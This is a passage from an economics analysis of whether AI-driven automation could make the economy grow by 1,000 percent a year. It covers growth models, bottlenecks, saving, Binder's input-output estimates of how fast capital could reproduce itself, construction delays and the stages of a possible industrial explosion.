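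Type II follows if machines also do the research and ideas do not become hard to find too quickly. Full automation is not always necessary. If tasks can replace one another easily enough for each to keep a constant share of spending, automating more than three quarters of the tasks in both production and research is enough, given Bloom's estimate. The published proof of this case contained a mistake, which Trammell found and repaired. If tasks cannot replace one another that easily, a few that only people can do will prevent the explosion.

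Ord doubts that output or intelligence could reach infinity in a finite time, because every feedback loop takes time. Engineers or machines have to design a better chip, manufacture it and install it before it can help to design the next one. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and the result stays finite however much each round adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord regards that as the normal case.

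Growth of 1,000 percent a year requires no infinity, so Ord's argument doesn't rule it out. But the argument is a reason to ask how long one round of building and improving takes. Each round would have to multiply output by 1.8 if it took three months, by 11 if it took a year, and by 121 if it took two years. Research may involve similar delays. Trammell and Korinek mention that some experiments have to be done one after another, which would cap technical progress however many researchers there were. They also mention knowledge that people or machines gain only by doing the work. In other models they describe, competition holds innovation back because an inventor earns profits only until a better invention appears. If inventions followed one another too quickly, nobody would recover the cost of making them.

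### Bottlenecks and Baumol's cost disease

Even if machines could do 95 percent of all work, the other 5 percent might still limit growth. A bottleneck is an input or task that holds back total output because it grows slowly and is hard to replace. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

Take an economy with two inputs, *X* (computing, say) and *Z* (care given by people). Each accounts for half of spending at first, and the elasticity between them is 0.5. Output is then

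1 / (0.5/*X* + 0.5/*Z*)

Suppose that *X* becomes eleven times as plentiful every year, while *Z* grows by 2 percent:

| Year | *X* | *Z* | Output | Growth of output | Share of spending on *X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 50% |
| 1 | 11 | 1.02 | 1.87 | 87% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 121 | 1.04 | 2.06 | 11% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1,331 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 14,641 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.1% | 0.007% |

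Output nearly doubles in the first year, because *X* had been scarce too. By the fourth year *X* still grows by 1,000 percent, but output barely grows, since it now depends almost entirely on *Z*. People also spend almost nothing on *X*, because it has become so cheap.

The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Farming shrank as a share of GDP in this way, while industries that improve slowly, such as many services, take up a growing share of spending. Aghion and colleagues see computing as a cautionary example. The fastest computer of 2016 did about 10¹¹ times as many calculations per second as one from the Second World War, yet economic growth did not speed up.

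How much output can grow depends heavily on the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study that puts it between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. If *Z* stayed fixed in the example, an unlimited amount of *X* would multiply output by at most 1.8 at the lower figure and by about 100 at the higher one. At an elasticity of exactly 1, output would have no ceiling, but *X* would have to grow 121-fold in a year for output to grow elevenfold.

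Machines could take over the slow tasks as well. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines each year take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. The economy approaches full automation, but growth settles at around 2 percent a year, and workers keep earning about two thirds of all income for the few tasks they have left. This may be why two centuries of automation have coincided with steady growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find in American data that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. But Jones and Tonetti expect "weak links", the essential tasks that remain hard to improve, to limit any explosion in growth.

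### A burst from rapid automation

A bottleneck that rules out sustained growth may still allow one very large jump. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which machines take over all but a fraction *f* of tasks and do them in practically unlimited amounts, while the workers they replace move to the tasks that remain. If the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and people still do a tenth of the tasks, output becomes a hundred times larger. For output to rise elevenfold, machines would have to do 70 percent of tasks. If that happened within a year, the economy would grow by 1,000 percent that year. If it took ten years, the economy would grow by 27 percent a year.

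The jump also depends on how much work the machines can do. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI contributed only nine times as much labour to each task as people do now, total output could rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation. The formula also assumes that displaced workers change occupations as fast as machines replace them. Most accountants could not become nurses within a few months, so the first year's gain would be smaller than the formula implies.

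Epoch AI built a model called GATE to simulate such a process over time. Potlogea and Ho report that with its standard settings, including an elasticity of about 0.6, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of them. In the model, then, growth can become explosive well before machines can do everything. But these rates are far below 1,000 percent, and they fall if tasks are harder to replace than the standard settings imply.

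Once AI does every essential task, growth depends on how fast the inputs to AI can grow. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which output needs to keep expanding, from supplementary work, which an economy could do without. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, after which the economy grows at the same rate as computing power. Hanson's 2001 model of machine intelligence, as summarised by Erdil and Besiroglu, gives a similar result. Annual growth rises from 4.3 percent to roughly the rate at which computing improves, which Hanson put at 40 percent.

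The computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, according to Trammell and Korinek. An economy that grew at that rate would expand by 130 percent a year. For growth of 1,000 percent, computing power would have to double almost three times as fast, and by then computing would make up so much of the economy that chipmakers could no longer expand by drawing money, workers and electricity from other industries.

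### The return that savers would demand

The capital-only model treats the saving share as given, but people choose how much to save. The standard account of that choice is the Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

*g* = (*r* − ρ)/θ

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, *r* is the return on saving, and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future because it is later. The number θ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if θ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

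Solving for the return gives *r* = ρ + θ*g*. People who expect to be eleven times richer next year have little reason to put anything aside for next year, so they would save only for an enormous reward. The following figures use an impatience of 3 percent a year and assume that savers receive everything capital earns after wear:

| θ | Return needed (continuous) | What $1 must become in a year | *A* needed | Share of output saved |
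|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.43 | $11 | 2.5 | 99% |
| 2 | 4.83 | $125 | 4.9 | 50% |
| 3 | 7.22 | $1,370 | 7.3 | 34% |

At this growth rate, the required return depends almost entirely on θ and hardly at all on impatience. The row for θ = 2 matches the earlier case in which people save half of output and *A* is 4.9. So people with fairly ordinary preferences would choose to save half of output if machines that productive existed.

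Reluctance to save can't hold growth down forever if technology keeps improving. Trammell and Korinek show that the return rises with *A*, and that with any fixed θ the saving share cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. Automation would also shift income towards the owners of capital, who tend to save more than people who live on wages. Over shorter periods, though, saving can matter a great deal. In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, annual growth under automation is either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

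Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, added that investors keep only part of the benefit they create, because other people copy their ideas. With θ = 1, he found that growth can be very fast only if investments on balance benefit people other than the investors, the saving share is close to the share of the benefit that investors keep, and even the worst project that anyone still funds earns a very high return. If investors keep half, as Hanson assumed "somewhat arbitrarily", growth of 1,000 percent per person needs a saving share of 49.7 percent and a total return of about 4.9 a year.

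In Hanson's equations, the saving share moves towards the required level by itself as returns rise. The requirement about the worst project is harder to meet. Investors race to be first, so they start each project as soon as it looks barely worthwhile, and most of the extra profit from a good idea is lost. A technology that makes some projects far more profitable may therefore do nothing for overall growth. To raise growth, it has to improve almost every form of capital. Hanson gives the example of electricity that costs nothing to generate, which would help consumers only a little because most of what they pay is for delivery. He thought it unlikely that any single technology could meet this requirement quickly, but he estimated that the gradual rise in saving might bring the world economy into a fast-growing state around 2150.

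Machines able to do all human work would come closer to Hanson's requirement than computers did in 1998, because nearly every project uses labour. But his list of possible bottlenecks also includes land, energy, waste disposal, courts and regulatory approval. Cheap labour would ease some of these much more than others.

### The next fifteen years

The three routes to explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu name are automated research, a fast-growing AI workforce and a single burst of automation. Moll and Imas, who see no ceiling on growth in theory, write that even an ordinary textbook model can produce an explosion. But they argue that such models depend on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold for growth to reach double digits:

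1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

How much each assumption on the list matters depends on how fast the economy grows, so it isn't clear-cut that all of them are needed. In the capital-only model, cyberattacks that destroyed a tenth of all capital every year would cancel out growth of 10 percent a year, but would reduce growth of 1,000 percent only to about 900 percent. Explosive technical progress, by contrast, matters more at higher growth rates. Double-digit growth may not need it, since Erdil and Besiroglu's AI workforce brings growth of 30 percent with no technical progress at all. Growth of 1,000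 percent almost certainly does, because capital has to become much more productive.

The assumption about buyers also becomes much stronger. If half of output is saved, half of everything the economy makes is new machines and buildings. Firms would order them only if they expected to sell about eleven times as much a year later, and each firm's sales would depend on all the others expecting the same. Baumol's cost disease threatens the assumption about spending. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services in which people value the human relationship. If spending shifted towards those, even perfect automation of everything else would add less and less to growth.

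Moll and Imas doubt that growth will reach double digits, but only over the next 10 to 15 years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the rest of the century and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even. Both could be right, since explosive growth that began in 2060 would be consistent with either view.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it unlikely that regulation will block explosive growth, since AI could bring a country great wealth and military power. They expect AI to be as hard to contain as England's industrial technology was. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled both out, and Parliament eventually gave up. This argument is much weaker for growth of 1,000 percent than for 30 percent. Governments would have to hold AI back for decades to prevent 30 percent growth, but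 they might only have to keep regulating as they do now to prevent a year of 1,000 percent. If new factories, medicines and power lines each waited a year for a permit, output could hardly grow elevenfold in that year.

These models may also be unreliable at such speeds. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy argued that the further one takes a model from the setting it was built to explain, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter. Besiroglu replied by pointing to past accelerations and to countries whose catch-up growth reached double digits. Those examples are a reasonable defence of taking 10 or even 30 percent seriously, but they offer little support for 1,000 percent, where the same equations have to work at a continuous growth rate about eighty times today's.

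### What delays growth and what stops it

Land, minerals and energy are the most obvious inputs an economy can't simply make more of. Trammell and Korinek treat them as one fixed input that earns 5 percent of income, slightly more than natural resources earn now. If its elasticity of substitution with everything else is 1, growth under full automation settles at 20 times the growth rate of technology. Technical progress of 1 percent a year would then compound to growth of 22 percent, and sustaining 1,000 percent would take progress of about 13 percent a year. Automated research might provide that, because the condition for acceleration still holds with *b* = 0.95 and Bloom's estimate for research.

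If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed input eventually takes almost all income and growth stops. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, noting that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, it would reach that rate after 288 years of 3 percent annual growth, but after only three and a half years of 1,000 percent growth.

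The economy would also have to consume different resources as it grew. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says that the kinds of resources people now use are not plentiful enough to support an economy 30 times today's size, so "really, really profound things have to happen" before it gets that big. Morris was talking about a century of growth at 3.5 percent a year, whereas an economy growing by 1,000 percent a year would reach that size in 17 months.

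Some obstacles would give way in time, while others would remain however advanced technology became:

| Obstacle | Effect on growth of 1,000 percent | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to save | Delays it | A higher return on capital |
| Expensive AI workers and robots | Delays it | Cheaper hardware and better software |
| Regulation | Delays it while every large economy takes part | One large economy that opts out |
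| Gradual adoption | Prevents it by spreading the gain over many years | Firms and institutions that can change within months |
| Essential work that people want other people to do | Blocks sustained growth at this rate | A change in what people want |
| A minimum time for building and testing | Blocks it if each round adds too little | Larger gains from each round |
| A fixed resource that nothing can replace | Blocks it for good, once the resource runs short | Nothing |

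Gradual adoption of automation can prevent explosive growth even if the economy ends up just as large. An elevenfold gain within one year is growth of 1,000 percent, but the same gain spread evenly over twenty years is growth of about 13 percent a year. Whether automation takes one year or twenty makes little difference to how rich the world will be in 2100.

A permanent ceiling on output need not prevent a short burst of very fast growth. If resources or human services limited output to a hundred times its present level, the economy could still grow by 1,000 percent a year for almost two years before reaching the limit.

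## How fast an automated economy could reproduce its own capital with today's methods

If machines did all the work, growth would depend on how quickly the existing factories, machines and power plants could produce more of themselves. Statistical agencies already collect most of the figures needed to estimate this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving who trained as a physicist, used American data to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in making more capital. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace every worker but that each industry otherwise produces exactly as it did in 2017, so his result shows the effect of automation without any other new technology.

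### From industry purchases to a growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The column for steel shows the value of the ore, coal and electricity used to make a dollar's worth of steel. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's later essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The table Binder uses divides the American economy into 398 sectors.

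Such a table covers only what an industry uses up. A steel mill also needs furnaces, cranes and buildings, so Binder adds a second table of the capital each industry must own per dollar of yearly output, broken down into about 60 kinds of asset. This capital totals about $34 trillion, including some $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power companies. A third table shows how much of it wears out each year. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value, and buildings and other structures 2 to 4 percent.

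If nothing goes to consumers or abroad, each sector's output has three uses. Other industries use some of it up, some replaces worn-out capital, and the rest becomes new capital. For all sectors at once,

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* is the list of outputs, *A* is the table of inputs used up, *D* is the table of wear, *B* is the table of capital needs and *g* is the growth rate.

An invented economy that makes only steel and machines shows how to solve this. A tenth of its buildings and machines wears out each year, and its needs are as follows:

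| | To make 1 unit of steel a year | To make 1 unit of machines a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Steel in buildings | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Machines in place | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose the economy makes one unit of each good a year. It uses up 0.5 units of steel, leaving 0.5 for buildings. Existing buildings contain 1 unit of steel, so this could expand them at a rate of 50 percent a year, or 40 percent after replacing what wears out. The one unit of new machines adds to a stock of two, so the stock of machines can also grow at 50 percent a year before wear and 40 percent after. With continuous compounding, the economy can therefore double every 21 months for as long as it keeps these proportions.

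Other proportions do worse, because whichever good is scarcer holds back the other:

| Steel made per unit of machines | Growth that the steel allows | Growth that the machines allow | Growth the economy can keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the best mix, each sector's output, minus inputs and wear, is the same multiple of the capital already in place. This multiple is called an eigenvalue. For tables of this kind, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that there is a single highest eigenvalue and that its mix has positive output in every sector. Binder solved the same problem with 398 goods instead of two.

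The resulting economy looks very different from today's. Machinery rises from 1.1 percent of output to 17 percent, construction from under 5 percent to almost 20, and basic metals from 0.6 percent to nearly 7. Robots make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent. Leontief's success with steel supports the calculation only modestly, because five years of fairly ordinary growth changed the economy much less.

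### What the American figures give

The growth rate depends a good deal on how many hours a week the machines run. The Census Bureau asks factories how much they could produce in a national emergency, with no limits on working hours but normal pauses for maintenance. Binder also considers a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. He expects a robot economy to operate between the two.

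| Continuous growth rate per year | Today's hours | Emergency hours | All 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Adding the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Adding costlier ores and fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Adding construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Adding consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Each row includes the adjustments from the rows above it. Before consumption, the ceiling at emergency hours is 0.59 a year, at which output would double in 14 months and grow by about 80 percent a year. At 168 hours a week, the ceiling is 0.95, and output would double in 9 months and grow by about 160 percent a year.

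Growth of 1,000 percent a year requires a rate of 2.40 a year, which is 2.5 to 4 times as high as these ceilings. Even the highest figure in the table, which assumes free labour, no delays and machines that never stop, is only about 300 percent a year. Automation alone therefore does not bring growth of 1,000 percent. Choosing better among existing and older production methods would not be enough either, since Binder estimates a rate of 1 to 2 a year for that.

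Industry in other rich countries gives results similar to America's. Binder repeated the simplest version of the calculation, with free labour and today's hours, for 18 rich countries, using coarser data. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures he considers distorted, the results range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. Using different methods, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tentatively estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* that robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology and abundant AI labour. Two separate approaches therefore give about a year, which is some reason to trust the order of magnitude.

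All these rates describe physical output. Binder does not convert them into GDP, because prices would change drastically once machines made everything. Real GDP might grow faster or more slowly than the tonnage of machines and steel.

### Robots, ores and consumers

The need to build robots reduces the growth rate surprisingly little. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, about as much as a car, and works almost without a break. At $30 an hour, it does $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The computers that control the robots cost even less per worker replaced. A $425,000 installation with eight AI chips replaces about 130 people, on his central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain.

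That estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. By Binder's own figures, if robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, growth at emergency hours would fall by about two fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46. Yet he writes in his later essay that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. Replying to readers under the name djbinder, he accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could be a strong drag, though he expects them to fall quickly.

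Rapid growth would also force miners to work poorer deposits with more equipment. If all mining needed twice as much capital per unit of output, the rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.70, and if it needed ten times as much, to 0.32. Most of the drop comes from oil and gas. Among the common metals, copper has the tightest supply. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent, and would be about 0.15 percent by the time the economy was ten times larger. At slightly lower grades, the copper atoms are dispersed in ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium is plentiful and can replace copper in most electrical uses.

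Oil would run out much sooner. Binder estimates that building a capital stock five times today's would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, but only about 1,500 billion remain. An economy growing at 80 percent a year would reach five times its size in under three years, and one growing at 1,000 percent would do so in eight months. It would have to switch to other energy sources while it grew, and building those sources takes a lot of capital. The rate before construction delays is 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage at the prices expected for 2030, and 0.50 with nuclear power, both well below the 0.70 in the table. Allowing for the same delays, growth would be around 50 percent a year instead of 80. Four hours of storage would also not keep a solar-powered economy running through the night.

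Consumption makes the largest difference. The last row of the table applies the Ramsey rule with θ = 1.5 and impatience of 10 percent a year, which lowers growth at emergency hours to 0.32, or 38 percent a year. Binder thinks competition could push saving higher than this. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the industrial output of the second after two years. This gives rivals a good reason to save more, but they still can't grow faster than they would by saving everything.

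### Why delays matter more at higher growth rates

A factory contributes nothing until it opens. If the economy sets aside the materials six months earlier, it does so when it is smaller, and the factory takes up a larger share of its output. At 3 percent growth the difference hardly matters. At 1,000 percent, output rises 3.3-fold in six months, so the factory in effect costs 3.3 times as much as one that opened at once. In general, a delay of *L* years multiplies the effective cost of capital by *e*^(*gL*):

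| Average delay | 3% growth | 80% growth | 160% growth | 1,000% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| 3 months | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.01 | 1.34 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 1.03 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 121 |

Faster growth makes delays more expensive, and that expense slows growth, so Binder looks for the growth rate that is consistent with the delay costs it creates. He assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Each makes up about half of the capital in a fast-growing economy. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and a six-month delay corresponds to a year of building. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

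Growth of 1,000 percent a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 2.40. At that rate, under the same assumption that half of all capital is delayed by one month and half by six, the effective cost of capital rises 2.3-fold. An economy would then need a growth rate of about 5.4 before delays to reach 2.40 after them. Binder's figures before delays are 0.70 and 1.20, so the productivity of capital would have to rise by a factor of roughly 4.5 to 8 to increase the growth rate after delays by a factor of 2.5 to 4.

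Better machines also help less as growth speeds up. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder illustrates this with an economy that has a single kind of capital, which takes six months to start producing. If growth is 0.59 a year, doubling the capital's productivity raises growth by about two thirds, to 0.97. If growth is already 2.40, doubling productivity raises it by only one third, to 3.2. Beyond a certain point, shortening the delay matters more than improving the machines. If structures took three months instead of six, the rate needed before accounting for delays would fall from 5.4 to 3.6.

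Some production times are hard to shorten. Binder estimates that, excluding order backlogs, a ship's hull takes 12 months to build, an airframe 9 to 12 months, a large power transformer 3 months and a wafer of advanced chips about 90 days. He expects robot crews working day and night to shorten many such times, some to a third of their current length, but concrete would still need time to set and furnace linings would still need time to cure. An economy growing by 1,000 percent a year would become eleven times larger in the 12 months it now takes to build a hull.

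### The years before fast growth begins

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries, which no real economy has. The United States, for example, has plenty of houses, shops and hospitals but makes few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long it would take to shift to the best mix. He imagines a planner who decides at every moment which of 71 sectors to expand, while people go on consuming as much as they do now.

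Machinery and metal production double within months because they start out small. Energy is the slowest of the essential sectors to double because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size. Without construction delays, energy doubles in 4.3 years at today's hours and in 2.4 years at emergency hours. With emergency hours, an average delay of half a year and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3, which means growth of about 17 percent a year at first and then about 35 percent.

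Saving more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed this up, because the industries that make capital can't expand any faster. Scrapping old buildings and machines for their parts saves a few months at most, because people still live and shop in most of the buildings and steel mills can use little of the material from a demolished house. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year, which roughly matches Epoch AI's separate estimates of how fast factories could make them.

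These times are optimistic in that the planner never misjudges demand and acts as soon as full automation arrives. But they may also be too long, because firms would probably have built many robots, chip factories and power plants before AI could do every job. Either way, full automation would not bring a sudden year of 1,000 percent growth with today's methods, since energy output could not double in the first two years.

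### Chips, buyers and the last few jobs

The most concrete objection to Binder's result is that making advanced computer chips requires extremely complex equipment with long delivery times. Doubling the stock of this equipment every year might be impossible, however much investors offered. Binder replies that chips, even if expensive, are a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, and that higher production can make up for longer lead times. He adds that he has not studied the question in detail and that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

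The small share of spending that goes to chips does not show that suppliers could double production in a year, because an input-output table is built on the assumption that doubling the inputs always doubles the output. Making up for long waits by producing more is also much cheaper at 80 percent growth than at 1,000 percent, where equipment that takes a year to arrive effectively costs eleven times as much. The objection leaves some doubt about annual doubling and makes growth of 1,000 percent considerably less likely.

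Another worry, which Moll and Imas share, is who would buy so much output. Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that states would also want weapons and industrial strength. A tenfold rise takes about four years at the 80 percent growth that Binder calculates, but less than one year at 1,000 percent. Once everyone had that living standard, further growth would depend on arms races, new products, or owners who wanted expansion for its own sake.

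Machines might also be unable to do some jobs. Binder answers that if one task in 20 still needed people, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. He thinks engineers would probably have automated the remaining task by then. They would have five years at a growth rate of 0.59, but only 15 months at 1,000 percent. Workers would also have to change jobs that quickly, as they would in a burst of rapid automation. Jobs such as babysitting and singing don't matter here, since building more factories doesn't require them.

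### Feasible and likely growth

Binder argues that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, because no mix of resource limits and construction delays brings his figures close to today's growth. Even the lowest rate in his main table, 0.23, works out to 26 percent a year. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks factories could not physically expand so fast, but not to Moll and Imas, who doubt that AI will spread through the whole economy within 10 to 15 years, or to anyone who expects people to spend most of the gains on services.

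Binder replies that slow adoption only postpones the explosion, and that a few more years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he expects competition between countries to defeat regulation in the end. Forethought, a research group that interviewed him in July 2026, summarises this as the view that competition makes restraint unstable. That may well be right over several decades, but Binder gives no probability for it, and one can't be calculated from input-output tables. Vasco Grilo made the same criticism when he reposted the interview by Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writing that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible "but say very little about its likelihood."

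## Faster technology, living organisms and physical limits

To grow by 1,000 percent a year, an automated economy would have to double every 3.5 months, about four times as fast as Binder calculates for today's production methods. Better methods could close part of that gap, and very small machines might close all of it, if anyone can build them. How long the economy could keep growing that fast depends on how much energy is available.

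### Faster growth without new inventions

Firms chose their present methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder works out how much faster an automated economy could grow if it changed its methods to suit free labour but invented nothing.

Binder is most confident about removing everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Running every plant as well as the best ones would add only a little. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, but Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. The rest of the gap comes from factors such as location, pricing and measurement error.

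Less durable equipment might help more. An economy that doubles every year grows more than a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long is a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all its life. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner is a better investment. Firms could also use more workers and less equipment, since Binder estimates that robots and computers would do a person's job for about 8 percent of the present wage.

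Binder also calculated the von Neumann growth rate from American input-output tables going back to 1947, assuming free labour, and found that it had more than halved since then. Technical progress in manufacturing has mostly meant replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but also the amount of capital needed per unit of output. If labour costs almost nothing, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little equipment may be a better investment than a modern one. He therefore had a computer choose the cheapest method for each good from those used in five different years. Only 97 of his 398 sectors make goods similar enough for such a comparison.

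| Methods used | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's, with nothing provided for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months | 140% |
| The same, with better management, flimsier equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months | 260 to 310% |
| The cheapest from any year, with nothing for human workers, better management and flimsier equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months | 440 to 530% |
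| Needed for 1,000 percent | 2.40 | 3.5 months | 1,000% |

All the estimates assume the shortest construction times that Binder thinks machines could achieve. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, and even the top of that range is annual growth of only 640 percent. He doubts that existing or older methods could go much higher.

The upper figures are also the least reliable. They include goods that Binder could compare across the decades only by inflation-adjusted sales, not by tonnes or kilowatt-hours. They also depend on how far engineers could slim down each kind of equipment, which he took from estimates by the AI model Claude that were not based on measurements. And they assume that nothing is left for consumption. Growing by 1,000 percent a year would almost certainly require technology that nobody has yet.

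### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar describe how such technology might arrive in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They expect AI to take over mental work before physical work, because robots are harder to train and factories take longer to build than software does. At first, people would do the physical work, with AI directing them.

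Workers in this first stage might wear cameras and microphones and receive constant advice. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that this doubles their productivity, that better-run firms triple output, and that office workers who move to manual jobs double it again. They round the combined gain to tenfold. If the whole gain came within a year, physical output would grow by 900 percent without any new robots.

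That is very unlikely. The three gains multiply only if the extra workers also have enough materials, machines and electricity, and in Binder's earlier calculation energy output took more than two years to double. The threefold gain from better-run firms also looks high compared with Binder's allowance, which is a third of a 50 percent gap. AI-directed labour may well bring a large one-time gain, but it would probably take years.

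In the second stage, robots do the physical work and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from two rough calculations that the number of robots could then double in about a year. One calculation starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half of its physical capital and so would need about two years to replace that capital. Running factories day and night under better management would shorten that time.

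The other calculation starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But someone also has to build the factories that make the robots. If a firm has to recover a factory's cost in one year instead of the usual ten, the factory adds ten times as much to the cost of each robot. Allowing for this and for the extra expense of building quickly raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one.

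Robot numbers can also rise quickly without any of this. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates growth driven by ordinary demand from a later stage in which robots build robots, and calculates that humanoid robots would have to increase by 73.5 percent a year from 2025 to match the number of people by 2050. Ordinary demand can expand production without self-replication, as it did for cars, so a boom in robot sales would be weak evidence that the later stage had begun.

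The third stage is manufacturing on a very small scale, eventually with machines that place individual atoms. Small things are generally faster to build, partly because they have more surface relative to their volume and can take in material faster. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimated that most industrial processes run five times as fast at one fifth of the size. He calculated that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks, which would multiply its output about 1,400-fold in a year. He noted that ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way, and the miniature economy would still have to build a full-sized one before it was much use. Binder's calculations hold the size of machines fixed, so they leave out any speedup from making machines smaller.

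### How experience could speed up growth

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. An experience curve shows cost falling regularly each time cumulative output doubles. If the cost of making machines halves, the same output pays for twice as many, and according to Davidson and Hadshar, the growth rate doubles.

Costs fall much faster for some technologies than for others. In the studies Davidson and Hadshar collected, halving the cost took between 1 and 2.5 doublings of production for computer and other hardware, between 2 and 10 for energy technologies, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips, a famous exception, needed only 0.2 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of 1 to 5.

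Suppose that the number of machines doubles every year at first and that every three doublings halve their cost. The first three doublings take three years. The next three take six months each, so after four and a half years there are 64 times as many machines and the number is doubling every three months. That is growth of 1,500 percent a year. If costs fall smoothly instead of in steps, growth reaches 1,000 percent after 3.1 years, when there are 41 times as many machines. In that case, the growth rate rises with the cube root of the number of machines, which is the hyperbolic equation that Roodman fitted to world history, with *B* at one third instead of 0.55.

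Construction delays make this much harder. The last two columns below repeat the calculation for an economy in which all capital takes six months to start producing. Growth again starts at one doubling a year.

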